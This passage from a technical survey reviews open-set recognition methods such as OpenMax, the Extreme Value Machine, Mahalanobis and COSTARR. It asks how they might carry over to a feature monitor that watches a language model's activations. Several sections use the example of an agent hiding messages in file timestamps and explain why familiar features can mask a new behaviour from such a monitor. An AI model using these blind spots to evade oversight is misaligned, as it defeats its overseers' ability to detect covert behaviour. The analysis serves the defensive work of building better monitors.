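Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class to a trained network. It uses the whole pattern of logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark gives a high logit to "hammerhead", fairly high ones to other sharks and whales, and very low ones to birds and baseballs. A fooling image designed to be classified as a hammerhead raises the "hammerhead" logit without reproducing the rest of the pattern.

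The preparation uses only known classes:

1. For each class, take the training images that the network classified correctly and average their vectors of logits. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to the mean.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest. The fitted function $F_j(d) = 1 - e^{-((d - \tau_j)/\lambda_j)^{\kappa_j}}$ serves as the probability that an input at distance $d$ from the mean of class $j$ is an outlier. The fit sets the shift $\tau_j$, the scale $\lambda_j$ and the shape $\kappa_j$.

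OpenMax then handles each new input as follows:

4. Rank the classes by logit and take the top $\alpha$ of them (10 in the experiments). Multiply the logit of the class at rank $r$ by $\omega = 1 - \frac{\alpha - r}{\alpha} F(d)$, where $d$ is the input's distance from that class's mean.
5. Add up everything that step 4 removed and make the total the logit of "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all $N + 1$ logits. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

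(The algorithm as printed has $1 - F$ where the paper's text calls for $F$. The formula in step 4 follows the text.)

A simplified example adjusts only the top class and omits the rank factor. The logits are $(5, 3, 1)$, and the input is so far from the mean of the first class that its outlier probability is 80%. The first logit therefore falls by 80%, from 5 to 1, and the 4 removed from it becomes the logit for "unknown". Softmax over $(1, 3, 1, 4)$ gives "unknown" a probability of 0.68 and lowers the first class's probability from 0.87 to 0.03.

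With an outlier probability of 50%, the logits become $(2.5, 3, 1)$ with 2.5 for "unknown", so lowering the first class's logit makes the second class win, with a probability of 0.43, instead of "unknown". The full method also checks the second class against its own mean, which makes this rarer, but Bendale and Boult saw OpenMax raise the probability of lower-ranked classes in this way.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier that knew 1,000 classes. The test set had 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold did, and 9,847 more than softmax without a threshold. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but beyond 20 distances it also rejected too many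 known ones. OpenMax typically failed on unknown classes that closely resembled known ones. For example, an unknown species of shark produces almost the same pattern of logits as a known one, so its distance from the known mean is small.

### What extreme value theory contributes

The tail fit in step 3 draws on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a large sample are distributed, much as the central limit theorem does for averages. Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. By the Fisher–Tippett theorem, if some rescaling $(M_n - b_n)/a_n$ converges to a non-degenerate distribution as $n$ grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull.

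Draws spread evenly between 0 and 1 give a simple example. All $n$ of them must be below $1 - z/n$ for the largest to be, so

$$P\!\left(M_n \le 1 - \frac{z}{n}\right) = \left(1 - \frac{z}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-z}$$

This is a reversed Weibull, the family for values with an upper limit. Turning the signs round gives an ordinary Weibull for the smallest of values with a lower limit, such as distances, which cannot be negative. A second theorem, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, describes by how much values exceed a high cut-off. For a large class of distributions, the excess $w$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

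$$G(w) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\zeta w}{\mu}\right)^{-1/\zeta}$$

Extreme value theory is attractive for open-set recognition because it lets a designer model the edge of the known data without knowing the shape of the whole distribution. The draws must be independent and come from one distribution, and there must be enough of them for the limit to be a good approximation. Bendale and Boult used a Weibull for the largest distances from a class mean, following earlier work that had found it to fit recognition scores. The first theorem does not single out a Weibull for these distances.

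A tail fit also describes only the known data. Suppose a class has 1,000 correctly classified training images and the Weibull is fitted to the 20 largest distances. An outlier probability of 80% then means roughly that the input is farther out than 16 of those 20, or 99.6% of the class. How likely the input is to be unknown also depends on how common unknown inputs are and how far out they tend to be, and the known data contain no information about either.

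### The Extreme Value Machine

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, apply the theory to individual training points instead of class means. For a training point $x_i$, their method (the EVM) finds the $\tau$ nearest points from other classes and halves each distance. Half the distance to a rival is where a boundary between the two would fall. These are the smallest of a set of positive numbers, so the theorem does lead to a Weibull, and the probability that a new input $x'$ belongs with $x_i$ is

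$$\Psi(x_i, x') = e^{-(\lVert x_i - x' \rVert / \lambda_i)^{\kappa_i}}$$

With $\lambda_i = 2$ and $\kappa_i = 3$, an input at distance 1 gets a probability of 0.88, one at distance 2 gets 0.37, and one at distance 4 gets 0.0003. The score for a class is the highest $\Psi$ among its points. If no class's score reaches a threshold $\delta$, the EVM labels the input "unknown". To save memory, the EVM drops points that others of the same class cover with a probability of at least 0.5. It kept about a quarter of the 64,817 training points for its first 50 ImageNet classes.

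The EVM limits open space risk by design because every region is confined to the area around training data. Its weakness is the choice of $\tau$, the number of neighbours used in the fit. Rudd and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose $\tau$ from the theory, and that it accounts for most of the variation in performance. They chose $\tau$ by treating some known classes as unknown during validation. This gave 75 neighbours on a dataset of letters, or 0.5% of the training data. On ImageNet it gave 33,998, about half the data, which is hard to think of as a tail. They argue that a space of 4,096 dimensions has many more directions in which a point can lie on the edge.

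*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) compared the EVM with simpler rules for recognising 602 enrolled people and rejecting strangers. The 1,070 "known unknowns" appeared in training as examples of people to ignore, while the 4,096 "unknown unknowns" were people the system had never seen. A threshold on cosine similarity worked well when everyone was enrolled but not with strangers. Linear discriminant analysis, which learns directions that separate the training groups, rejected the known unknowns very well but the unknown unknowns poorly. The EVM handled both about equally well. The discriminant analysis result suggests that a monitor trained on collected examples of "other" behaviour may learn to detect those examples and little else.

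### Reconstruction with a class label

*C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) fits tail distributions to the reconstruction errors of a class-conditioned autoencoder. Oza and Patel first train an ordinary classifier, then freeze its encoder and train a decoder that receives the encoded image and a class label. The decoder learns to rebuild the image when the label is right and to output a different image when the label is wrong, so a wrong label gives a poor reconstruction. At test time the decoder tries every known label. If dogs are a known class and foxes are not, it should reconstruct a dog well under "dog" and a fox badly under every label. The system therefore answers "unknown" if the smallest error exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

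To set $\tau$, Oza and Patel fit one generalised Pareto distribution to the largest errors under right labels and another to the smallest errors under wrong labels, which stand in for unknown inputs. They then minimise

$$(1 - p_u)\,P_{\text{right}}(r > \tau) + p_u\,P_{\text{wrong}}(r < \tau)$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error and $p_u$ is an assumed share of unknown inputs. The first term counts known images that the system would reject and the second counts unknown ones that it would accept.

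On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the method reached an AUROC of 0.748, against 0.577 for softmax and 0.576 for OpenMax. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 0.895, against 0.677 for softmax and 0.695 for OpenMax. In a separate test on faces, a decoder trained only on correct labels got worse quickly as the number of unknown people grew, while one also trained on wrong labels stayed fairly stable. A threshold based on the tail fit worked better than one taken from the raw errors. The method requires one pass through the decoder for every known class.

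### A well-trained ordinary classifier does about as well

These gains looked large because the softmax baseline was poorly trained. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained it for longer, with more varied training images and other standard improvements. On TinyImageNet, this raised its AUROC from 0.577 to 0.827 without any open-set method. Replacing the highest softmax probability with the highest logit then gave 0.830. On CIFAR-10, the better training raised AUROC from 0.677 to 0.901, and using the highest logit raised it to 0.936. Both final figures are higher than the class-conditioned autoencoder's on the same benchmarks. When they gave a leading specialised method the same improved training, its average differed from that of the maximum-logit score by 0.03 percentage points.

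Maximum-logit scoring works because it keeps information that softmax discards. The logits $(5, 3, 1)$ and $(1, -1, -3)$ have the same softmax probabilities, but their highest logits are 5 and 1, so only the second looks like a weak match.

Across methods and small benchmarks, accuracy on known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for rejecting unknown ones. On ImageNet, across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Choosing unknown classes similar to the known ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 percentage points, while raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

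In most later results, the older methods add little. *COSTARR* (2025), which introduces a newer scoring method, concludes that OpenMax and the EVM were not much better than a good closed-set classifier. In *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks* (2026), adding OpenMax to a small network that identifies people by their hands raised its open-set accuracy from 74.2% to 74.3%. An ensemble of decision trees reached 91.3% on the same task.

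*COSTARR* names PostMax as the state of the art among earlier methods. As *SmoothOperator* (2026) describes it, PostMax divides the maximum logit by the length of the activation in the layer before the logits, then converts the result to a probability with a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to correctly classified training examples. It divides by length because unknown inputs to large models tend to have longer activations. Vaze and colleagues had justified the maximum logit with earlier findings that unknown inputs have shorter activations. Both may be true of the networks studied, so anyone using length as a signal has to check whether unknown inputs have longer or shorter activations in the network being monitored.

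No scoring rule is best in every setting. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) compares several rules on photographs of African and Swedish animals. One of them, NNGuide, weights a classifier's confidence by the input's similarity to its nearest training examples.

| Scoring rule | AUROC, African animals | AUROC, Swedish animals |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.931 | 0.912 |
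| OpenMax | 0.925 | 0.916 |
| PostMax | 0.942 | 0.806 |
| NNGuide | 0.929 | 0.978 |

PostMax is the best of these four on one continent and the worst on the other.

*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent comparison. It combines five ways of training a classifier with five methods of scoring its outputs. On small benchmarks, the three training methods that used known unknowns all beat ordinary training, by up to 5.9 percentage points on a combined measure of classification and rejection. On the hardest ImageNet test, two of the three did worse than ordinary training with most scoring methods. These two push the activations of known unknowns towards zero length. When the known unknowns resemble a known class, that class's activations also shrink towards zero, and the network can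 no longer recognise the class reliably. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse.

The third method adds an "unknown" class and trains it like any other class. It avoided the collapse, and it gave the best large-scale results when combined with PostMax or a related rule called GHOST. They conclude that small benchmarks do not predict large-scale performance when training uses known unknowns. Good results on a small benchmark may therefore not carry over to a monitor with tens of thousands of features.

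### From exclusive classes to features that fire together

Researchers tested all these methods on images or hand positions, not on a language model's features, so the tests don't show whether the methods would work in a feature monitor. The methods also assume that each input belongs to one known class or to none. Scheirer and colleagues state a related assumption, that an example is either positive or negative for a class and that classes are not nested. Features break both assumptions, because many fire on the same token and some, such as "code" and "unsafe code", are nested. For an agent hiding messages in timestamps, a monitor should report both "editing a file" and "something not in the catalogue".

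OpenMax moves score from known classes to "unknown", which makes sense when an input can have only one answer. This step has no good counterpart in a monitor, because an activation can contain both a real "security bypass" and something new. Reducing the strength of "security bypass" because the activation looks odd might cancel a correct alarm. A monitor should report its rejection score next to the feature strengths without changing them.

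The mean activation vector doesn't carry over either. Suppose "editing a file" always fires at strength 2, together with 4 of 100 other features at strength 3 each, and all feature directions are at right angles to one another. If every set of four is equally likely, each of the 100 has an average strength of 0.12, and every ordinary activation is 5.88 from the mean. Adding an unknown feature of strength 3 raises the distance to 6.60, while adding a fifth known feature instead raises it to 6.55, so the distance hardly distinguishes an unknown feature from an additional known one.

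OpenMax has a version of this problem with images. Bendale and Boult describe a photograph of an agama (a lizard) and a jeep, both known classes. OpenMax rejected the whole photograph but accepted each object when they cropped the photograph around it.

The EVM would work poorly for a similar reason. There are 3.9 million ways to choose 4 features out of 100, and no training set has a point near every combination.

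Some steps can work on one feature at a time. Mendes Júnior and colleagues describe an earlier system by Heflin and others that gives each class its own bounded region and lets an input have several labels. Each feature could similarly have an upper limit as well as a lower one, set by fitting the tail of its strengths on ordinary data. If "security bypass" has never exceeded 9 and now reads 40, the monitor should mark the label as doubtful but still raise the alarm. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, make a similar change for image classes. They test whether there is enough evidence that the input belongs to the predicted class, instead of whether the input's overall score is high enough. At the same rate of rejecting known images, this substantially reduced confident mistakes on unknown images close to a known class.

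Checks on single features have two drawbacks. Running fifty checks per token, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, could flag up to 5% of ordinary tokens. The checks can also test only features that fire. Heflin's system returns "unknown" when no class accepts the input, but a language model's activation nearly always contains something familiar, so the system would almost never return "unknown". Maximum-logit scoring has the same weakness if the strongest feature replaces the highest logit, because one strong, correct "editing a file" feature keeps the score high whatever else is present.

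The link between accuracy and rejection is also hard to apply to SAEs. Image classifiers can be scored against correct labels, which SAE features mostly lack. The nearest substitute is reconstruction quality, but the SAE without a clean refusal feature explained nearly as much variance as the one with it. A class-conditioned autoencoder works partly because it is trained on wrong labels, whereas an SAE's loss only rewards good reconstruction.

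Fitting the tail of a single number for the whole activation, such as the length of the residual, carries over unchanged. The designer collects that number on ordinary text, fits a distribution to the largest values and rejects activations beyond a chosen point. The fit assumes independent values, but neighbouring tokens in a document have related activations. A million tokens from a thousand documents therefore contain much less information about rare values than a million independent tokens would, and a fit that ignores this will make the threshold look more certain than it is.

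## Detecting missing familiar features versus detecting new ones

A classifier of cats, dogs and horses could reject a picture of a fox because something familiar is missing, such as a dog's floppy ears, or because something new is there, such as a fox's tail. In 2022 Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that deep open-set methods work almost entirely by detecting that familiar features are missing.

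The logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the activation $z$ in the layer before it (leaving out a constant):

$$v_k = \sum_j w_{k,j}\, z_j$$

Suppose the "dog" class gives a weight of 1 each to fur, a muzzle and floppy ears, and a typical dog activates each feature at 3, for a logit of 9. A fox has the fur and the muzzle but not the floppy ears, so its logit is 6, and a threshold of 7 on the maximum logit rejects it. The fox's tail did not affect the result, because nothing in training led the network to detect it.

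### The evidence for the hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer began by counting active features in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. About 10 features exceeded a strength of 1 on images from those six classes, compared with about 6 on images from the other four.

Their main experiment used photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds, boats and dogs, and held out seven, including buses and cats. They blurred each known object but not its background to find which features depended on the object. Then they measured, in 857 images of held-out classes, how far each feature's contribution to the highest logit, $w_{k,j} z_j$, fell below its usual value for the predicted class.

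Features that detect the object and count in favour of the class accounted for virtually all the variation in the scores. A new object could also lower the logit by activating features that count against the class, which would be a response to something present, but this hardly happened. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, the weakness of the features in favour explained 6.23 of a total fall of 7.53, while features that detect an object and count against the class explained 0.13.

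Next they tested three predictions:

- Hiding part of a known object should make it look new. When they blurred the known objects, AUROC for telling known images from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- Training on more classes should help, because it gives the network more features that an input can lack. Adding 80 classes to a ten-class problem raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.
- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which looks at the whole activation instead of the features that matter for one class. On five tests the maximum logit scored between 0.73 and 0.88, and the Mahalanobis distance between 0.45 and 0.63.

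This is good evidence about the maximum logit on images, but weaker evidence about deep open-set methods in general. The simplest version of the hypothesis also implies that unknown inputs produce activation vectors with smaller norms than known inputs do, but in some large networks the norms are larger.

### Why an added feature passes

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted, but did not test, that a new object will go unnoticed when it appears in a picture with a familiar one, because the familiar object still activates all its usual features and keeps the maximum logit high. This is the prediction that matters most for a monitor. An agent that hides messages in file timestamps is still editing files, so the usual file-editing features would activate and a monitor that checks only for missing familiar features could miss the hidden messages.

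A score can completely miss an added feature. In the earlier toy catalogue, "editing a file" is $(1, 0, 0)$ and "formatting a date" is $(0, 1, 0)$. Suppose a routine edit produces the activation $(4, 3, 0)$. The monitor measures the strengths $(4, 3)$ and compares them with the routine pattern by cosine similarity. Adding a new feature at strength 5 along $(0, 0, 1)$ changes the activation to $(4, 3, 5)$, but the measured strengths are still $(4, 3)$, so the cosine is exactly 1 however strong the new feature is.

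A harmless edit that involves no dates gives $(4, 0)$ and a cosine of 0.8. A monitor that rejects low cosines would therefore reject the harmless edit before the new behaviour. If the new feature overlaps with a known one, the cosine changes only slightly. For example, a new feature along $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ changes the strengths to $(4, 6)$ and gives a cosine of 0.94, which is still higher than for the harmless edit.

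An attacker could exploit this by adding familiar features to an input that contains something new. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies this threat and includes maximum softmax probability as one of the familiarity scores. Something new may also go undetected when no familiar features have been added, because it resembles something known. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the familiarity trap.

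### Distances between whole activations

The obvious remedy is to compare whole activations instead of only the strengths of known features. In the example, $(4, 3, 5)$ is 5 away from $(4, 3, 0)$, and the new feature accounts for all of that distance.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, did this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures displacement relative to how much the known data vary in each direction. For an activation $h$, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

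$$D(h) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean activation of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the shared covariance of the training activations around their class means. Suppose the known activations have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between them. Moving 2 units from the class mean in the first direction adds $(2/2)^2 = 1$ to the score, while moving 1 unit in the second adds $(1/0.1)^2 = 100$. A new property that shifts activations in a direction where known data hardly vary therefore raises the score sharply, even if every familiar feature is intact.

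In one test, Lee and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the maximum softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Combining scores from several layers raised this to 91%, and when each image was also altered slightly to increase its confidence score, the figure rose to 96%. Layers before the last often separated the two groups better, which suggests that the early layers still carried information the last one had dropped. The weights for combining the layers came from a small classifier fitted to validation samples, so part of the gain depends on having suitable samples.

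House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles. Dietterich and Guyer got poor results with the same score on a much harder task, detecting new classes from the same dataset as the known ones. That task is also closer to what a monitor faces.

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on their networks' activations and rejected it. Their own score needs no assumption about shape. It scales every activation to length 1 and takes the distance to the $k$-th nearest training activation:

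$$r_k(h) = \left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} - z_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the scaled training activations. On CIFAR-10, with $k = 50$, it accepted 29% of unknown images on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones, against 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The average hides a split, because the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five unknown datasets and very badly on the other two. On photographs of places it accepted 84%, against 48% for nearest neighbours.

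Researchers have since used scaling to length 1 with the Mahalanobis distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes this method, Mahalanobis++, which fits its means and covariance to scaled activations, and *MahaVar* (2026) builds on it. Scaling removes any dependence on length, which helps when length is misleading, but it also means the distance stays the same if every feature doubles at once.

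### What the network never encoded

Both distances can respond to a new feature only if it changes the network's activation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs. The activations for cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

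To see how much of the failure came from the activations themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both known and unknown examples, although a real detector would have no unknown examples to train on. On the harder ImageNet tests, the classifier could not fully separate the two. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these activations. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear boundary might separate examples that a linear one cannot, but a detector trained without unknown examples is unlikely to find that boundary.

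Even a feature that the network encodes can be hard to detect when activations have many dimensions. If known activations are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. A new feature that shifts the activation by 5 standard deviations in one direction adds 25 to the squared distance. That is about three standard deviations of the squared distance in 32 dimensions, which is easy to see, but just over a quarter of one in 4,096 dimensions, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

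Li and colleagues measured this effect by keeping only the directions most useful for detecting a given set of unknown images, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that helped with one unknown dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the unknown inputs look like.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, explain why networks with a narrow job discard so much. Split an input into the part that determines its class, $x_y$, and an independent part that identifies its domain, $x_d$, such as whether it is an X-ray at all. In an idealised account of training, the network's representation $z$ minimises

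$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much predicting the label $y$ matters. If every training image is an X-ray, keeping $x_d$ raises the first term and does nothing for the second. Yang and colleagues prove that the best representation then has $I(x_d; z) = 0$. Their illustration is a classifier that calls the purple cartoon character Barney a dinosaur, ignoring that he is purple.

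Real networks compress less than this. For networks trained on medical images, the FPR95 for handwritten digits was 53%. That is very poor for such an easy distinction, but it would be about 95% if the activations held no information about the domain. Measuring nearest-neighbour distance in a general-purpose vision network instead cut the average FPR95 for images from other domains to 0.9%. But the same detector had an FPR95 of 79.7% for new classes within the domain, because the general network lacked the fine distinctions the specialised one had learned. Yang and colleagues therefore use the two networks in sequence.

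Language models learn to predict text of every kind, so their activations probably keep much more information about the input than a three-class image classifier's do. The catalogue of known features is likely to be narrower than the activations. A monitor that computes distances from a handful of probe outputs therefore discards most of what the model encoded, which is a good reason to compute them on the full activation. But full activations bring back the problem of irrelevant directions, and new mixtures of familiar features can look unknown, as they can with the EVM.

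### Scoring the part that the encoder leaves unexplained

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, made an early attempt to score novelty directly. They trained encoders to recognise one normal class at a time and gave each test image a combined score:

$$A(x) = F(x) + w\,G(x)$$

$F$ is the familiarity score, the sum of the distances from the image's activation to the two nearest normal activations. $G$ is the novelty score, and $w$ balances the scales of $F$ and $G$.

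To compute $G$ they used a B-cos network, a design whose whole calculation for a given input reduces to a single linear map. The weights of that map, $\theta(x)$, have the same shape as the input and show which parts of it the network responded to. Training pushes these weights to line up with the input, so whatever they fail to line up with is the part left unexplained:

$$G(x) = 1 - \cos(\theta(x), x)$$

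If an image has two parts and the network responds only to the first, $\theta$ points along $(1, 0)$. The image $(3, 0)$ then has a cosine of 1 with $\theta$ and a novelty score of 0. Adding a new object in the second part gives $(3, 4)$, which lowers the cosine to 0.6 and raises the score to 0.4, although the familiar part has not changed. The maximum logit does not respond to the new object.

Sivaprasad and Fritz compared the explanation with the image itself to detect manufacturing defects, and with the output of a later layer to detect unfamiliar kinds of object.

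The method's reported average AUROC across eight benchmarks is 95.3, on a scale of 0 to 100, against 93.8 for the next best method, which uses familiarity alone. However, its eight listed results average only 94.6, so the gain is probably nearer 0.7 points than 1.5. It scored slightly lower than the next best method on cars (90.5 against 90.8) and much lower on manufacturing defects than a method designed for them (89.3 against 99.1).

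They also report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies when they add the novelty score to the familiarity score, though their text switches between "false positives" and "false negatives" for this result. They chose the thresholds with an oracle that knew the right answers, so the reduction should be smaller in a deployed system. A comparison by class is better evidence of what the novelty score adds. When the normal class was dogs and the anomalies came from a similar class, accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91, and for birds it rose from 0.87 to 0.96. It did not change for airplanes, cats and trucks.

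The weakness of $G$ is that something unexplained isn't necessarily new. An encoder trained to recognise dogs may ignore grass, and if the 4 in $(3, 4)$ represented grass, the score would still be 0.4. Since $G$ uses no normal examples, it cannot discount what the encoder routinely ignores. A monitor using the same idea would need a baseline for how much of an ordinary activation goes unexplained, and in which directions.

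### COSTARR and the features that a class ignores

*COSTARR* builds on the familiarity hypothesis and proposes the attenuation hypothesis to explain why classifiers behave this way. According to this hypothesis, a classifier learns small weights for features that don't help to recognise a class, so their activity has little effect on that class's logit. This helps the classifier tell known classes apart, but it also discards information that could show that an input belongs to none of them.

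Let $F$ be the activation before the last layer and $W_j$ the weights of class $j$. Multiplying them entry by entry gives $H_j = F \odot W_j$, whose entries sum to the logit (again leaving out a constant). $F$ therefore describes the features before the weights act on them, and $H_j$ describes them afterwards. The method works as follows:

1. For each class, join $F$ and $H_j$ into one long vector, and average these vectors over the training images that the network classified correctly.
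2. For a new input, find the class with the highest logit and rescale that logit to lie between 0 and 1, using the range of logits seen in training.
3. Take the cosine similarity between the input's joined vector and the class's average, and rescale it from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3, and reject the input if the product is too low.

The file-editing example shows how this helps. We treat routine file edits as a class with weights $(1, 1, 0)$ and mean activation $(4, 3, 0)$, and divide logits by 10. The table gives several scores for a typical edit, an edit without its usual date formatting, and an edit with something new added.

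| Activation | Cosine of known strengths | Highest logit | Nearest-neighbour distance | COSTARR score | Length outside the known features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: (4, 3, 0) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| One feature missing: (4, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0 |
| One feature added: (4, 3, 5) | 1 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 5 |

The COSTARR score falls from 0.70 to 0.64 when a new feature appears, while the highest logit stays at 7. The score falls much further when a familiar feature is missing, because the logit drops as well.

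*COSTARR* describes one ImageNet class whose average logit was 8.96 on known images and 8.14 on the unknown images most easily mistaken for it. COSTARR scores separated the two groups far more clearly, averaging 0.65 and 0.37. In the main tests, which used five networks and four sets of unknown images, the method had the best overall accuracy in all 20 combinations, at thresholds chosen on separate validation images. Its lead over PostMax ranged from 0.1 to 7 percentage points and was mostly below 2 points on the four more modern networks.

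When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found that most of the benefit came from $F$. $F$ alone performed 0.1 to 2.7 points below the full score on a measure that combines classification and rejection across thresholds. $H$ alone was nearly as good as the full score on two modern networks but much worse on the older ResNet-50, where it reached 0.43 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for the full score. So the attenuated features do contain useful information, but on modern networks the method needs fewer of its parts than the hypothesis suggests.

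COSTARR only partly answers the familiarity hypothesis. It shows that a score can use features that the winning class ignores, so absence from the logit isn't the only usable signal. But the network learned all of these features in order to recognise known classes, and COSTARR's cosine falls in the same way whether a feature is missing or an extra one has appeared. COSTARR therefore stays mostly within the hypothesis, although it measures departure from a familiar pattern more completely than a logit does. A feature monitor would also have to replace COSTARR's class averages, as it would OpenMax's.

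### What would be direct evidence in a feature catalogue

Direct evidence of novelty should rise when something new is added and every known feature stays the same, but not when a known feature merely disappears. Only the last column of the table does this. A monitor cannot compute that column for a real SAE because the SAE's overlapping features span nearly the whole space. The closest available measure is the SAE's reconstruction error.

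Features in the catalogue that the SAE has learned but nobody has labelled can provide another kind of direct evidence. If feature 31,407 was inactive across a large sample of ordinary use and now fires strongly, something is present that the labels do not cover. Unlabelled features fire constantly, so the earlier inactivity matters as much as the firing.

Researchers could test any proposed novelty score by treating a known feature as unknown. For example, they could delete "formatting a date" and its close neighbours from the catalogue, collect activations in which the deleted feature is strong, and make a copy of each with only that feature subtracted. A score that detects novelty should be higher for the original than for the copy. As a control, they would subtract a feature that is still in the catalogue, such as "editing a file". If the score rises, it is responding to the absence of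 a familiar feature. This test is easier than the real task, because a feature that an SAE once learned is probably more common and cleaner than one it never found.

A high score would not show whether the new component affects the model's behavior. Removing the component from the activation and rerunning the model would help answer that. If the agent then stops changing timestamps but otherwise works as before, the component contributed to the timestamp changes. If nothing changes, the component may have been noise, or the network may carry the same information elsewhere.

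## Reconstruction error as a sign of an uncatalogued feature

If an SAE has no direction for a concept, it should reconstruct activations that contain the concept less accurately. A monitor that already runs an SAE can measure the reconstruction error with little extra compute.

Unusually bad reconstruction would reveal an anomaly even if the SAE had no feature for it. This matters because an SAE learns its catalogue from data, and nobody has training examples of an anomaly that nobody has foreseen. The SAE still couldn't name the anomaly without such examples, since a large error shows only that the description is incomplete.

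Sparsity may not help here, because measuring the size of the error doesn't require individual features. An ordinary autoencoder with a narrow middle layer might work as well and be easier to train. But the SAE's error has one advantage for a monitor that reports SAE features, since it measures how much of the activation the report leaves out.

### Errors on unfamiliar text and images

The most direct evidence comes from the small SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues trained on the residuals of existing SAEs. The table gives the share of variance explained before and after adding the small SAEs' features, for one existing SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B and one on Llama 3.1 8B.

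| Text | Qwen SAE | Qwen SAE with added features | Llama SAE | Llama SAE with added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 72% | about 72% | 67% | about 67% |
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% | 55% | 70% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% | 66% | 71% |
| United Nations debates | 69% | 77% | 67% | 76% |

The Qwen SAE left 28% of the variance unexplained on general text and 54% on Russian. The added features removed nearly all of that difference, although only about five of them were active on a typical token. So a few missing directions per token accounted for most of the extra error, as expected if uncatalogued features raise reconstruction error.

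The results for the Llama SAE are less encouraging. It explained 67% of the variance on both general text and United Nations debates, so its average error did not indicate that any features were missing. Yet adding features learned from its residuals raised the variance explained on the debates to 76%. Part of that gain may come from a narrow kind of text being easy to fit. Even so, an SAE can evidently lack useful features for a domain where its error looks normal, perhaps because the rest of the text is easy to reconstruct.

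For images, *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) reports a test with PatchCore, a detector that compares patches of an image with stored patches of normal images. Replacing PatchCore's activations with their SAE reconstructions, which discards the residual, lowered its average AUROC from 0.872 to 0.837 across 40 categories. On corrupted images, the AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.776. The residual therefore contained some information about anomalies, but most of what the detector used was in the reconstruction.

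### Most of the error is predictable

A monitor has to judge individual activations, and reconstruction error varies a great deal between ordinary tokens. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies where this variation comes from. "Dark matter" here means the part of an activation that an SAE fails to explain.

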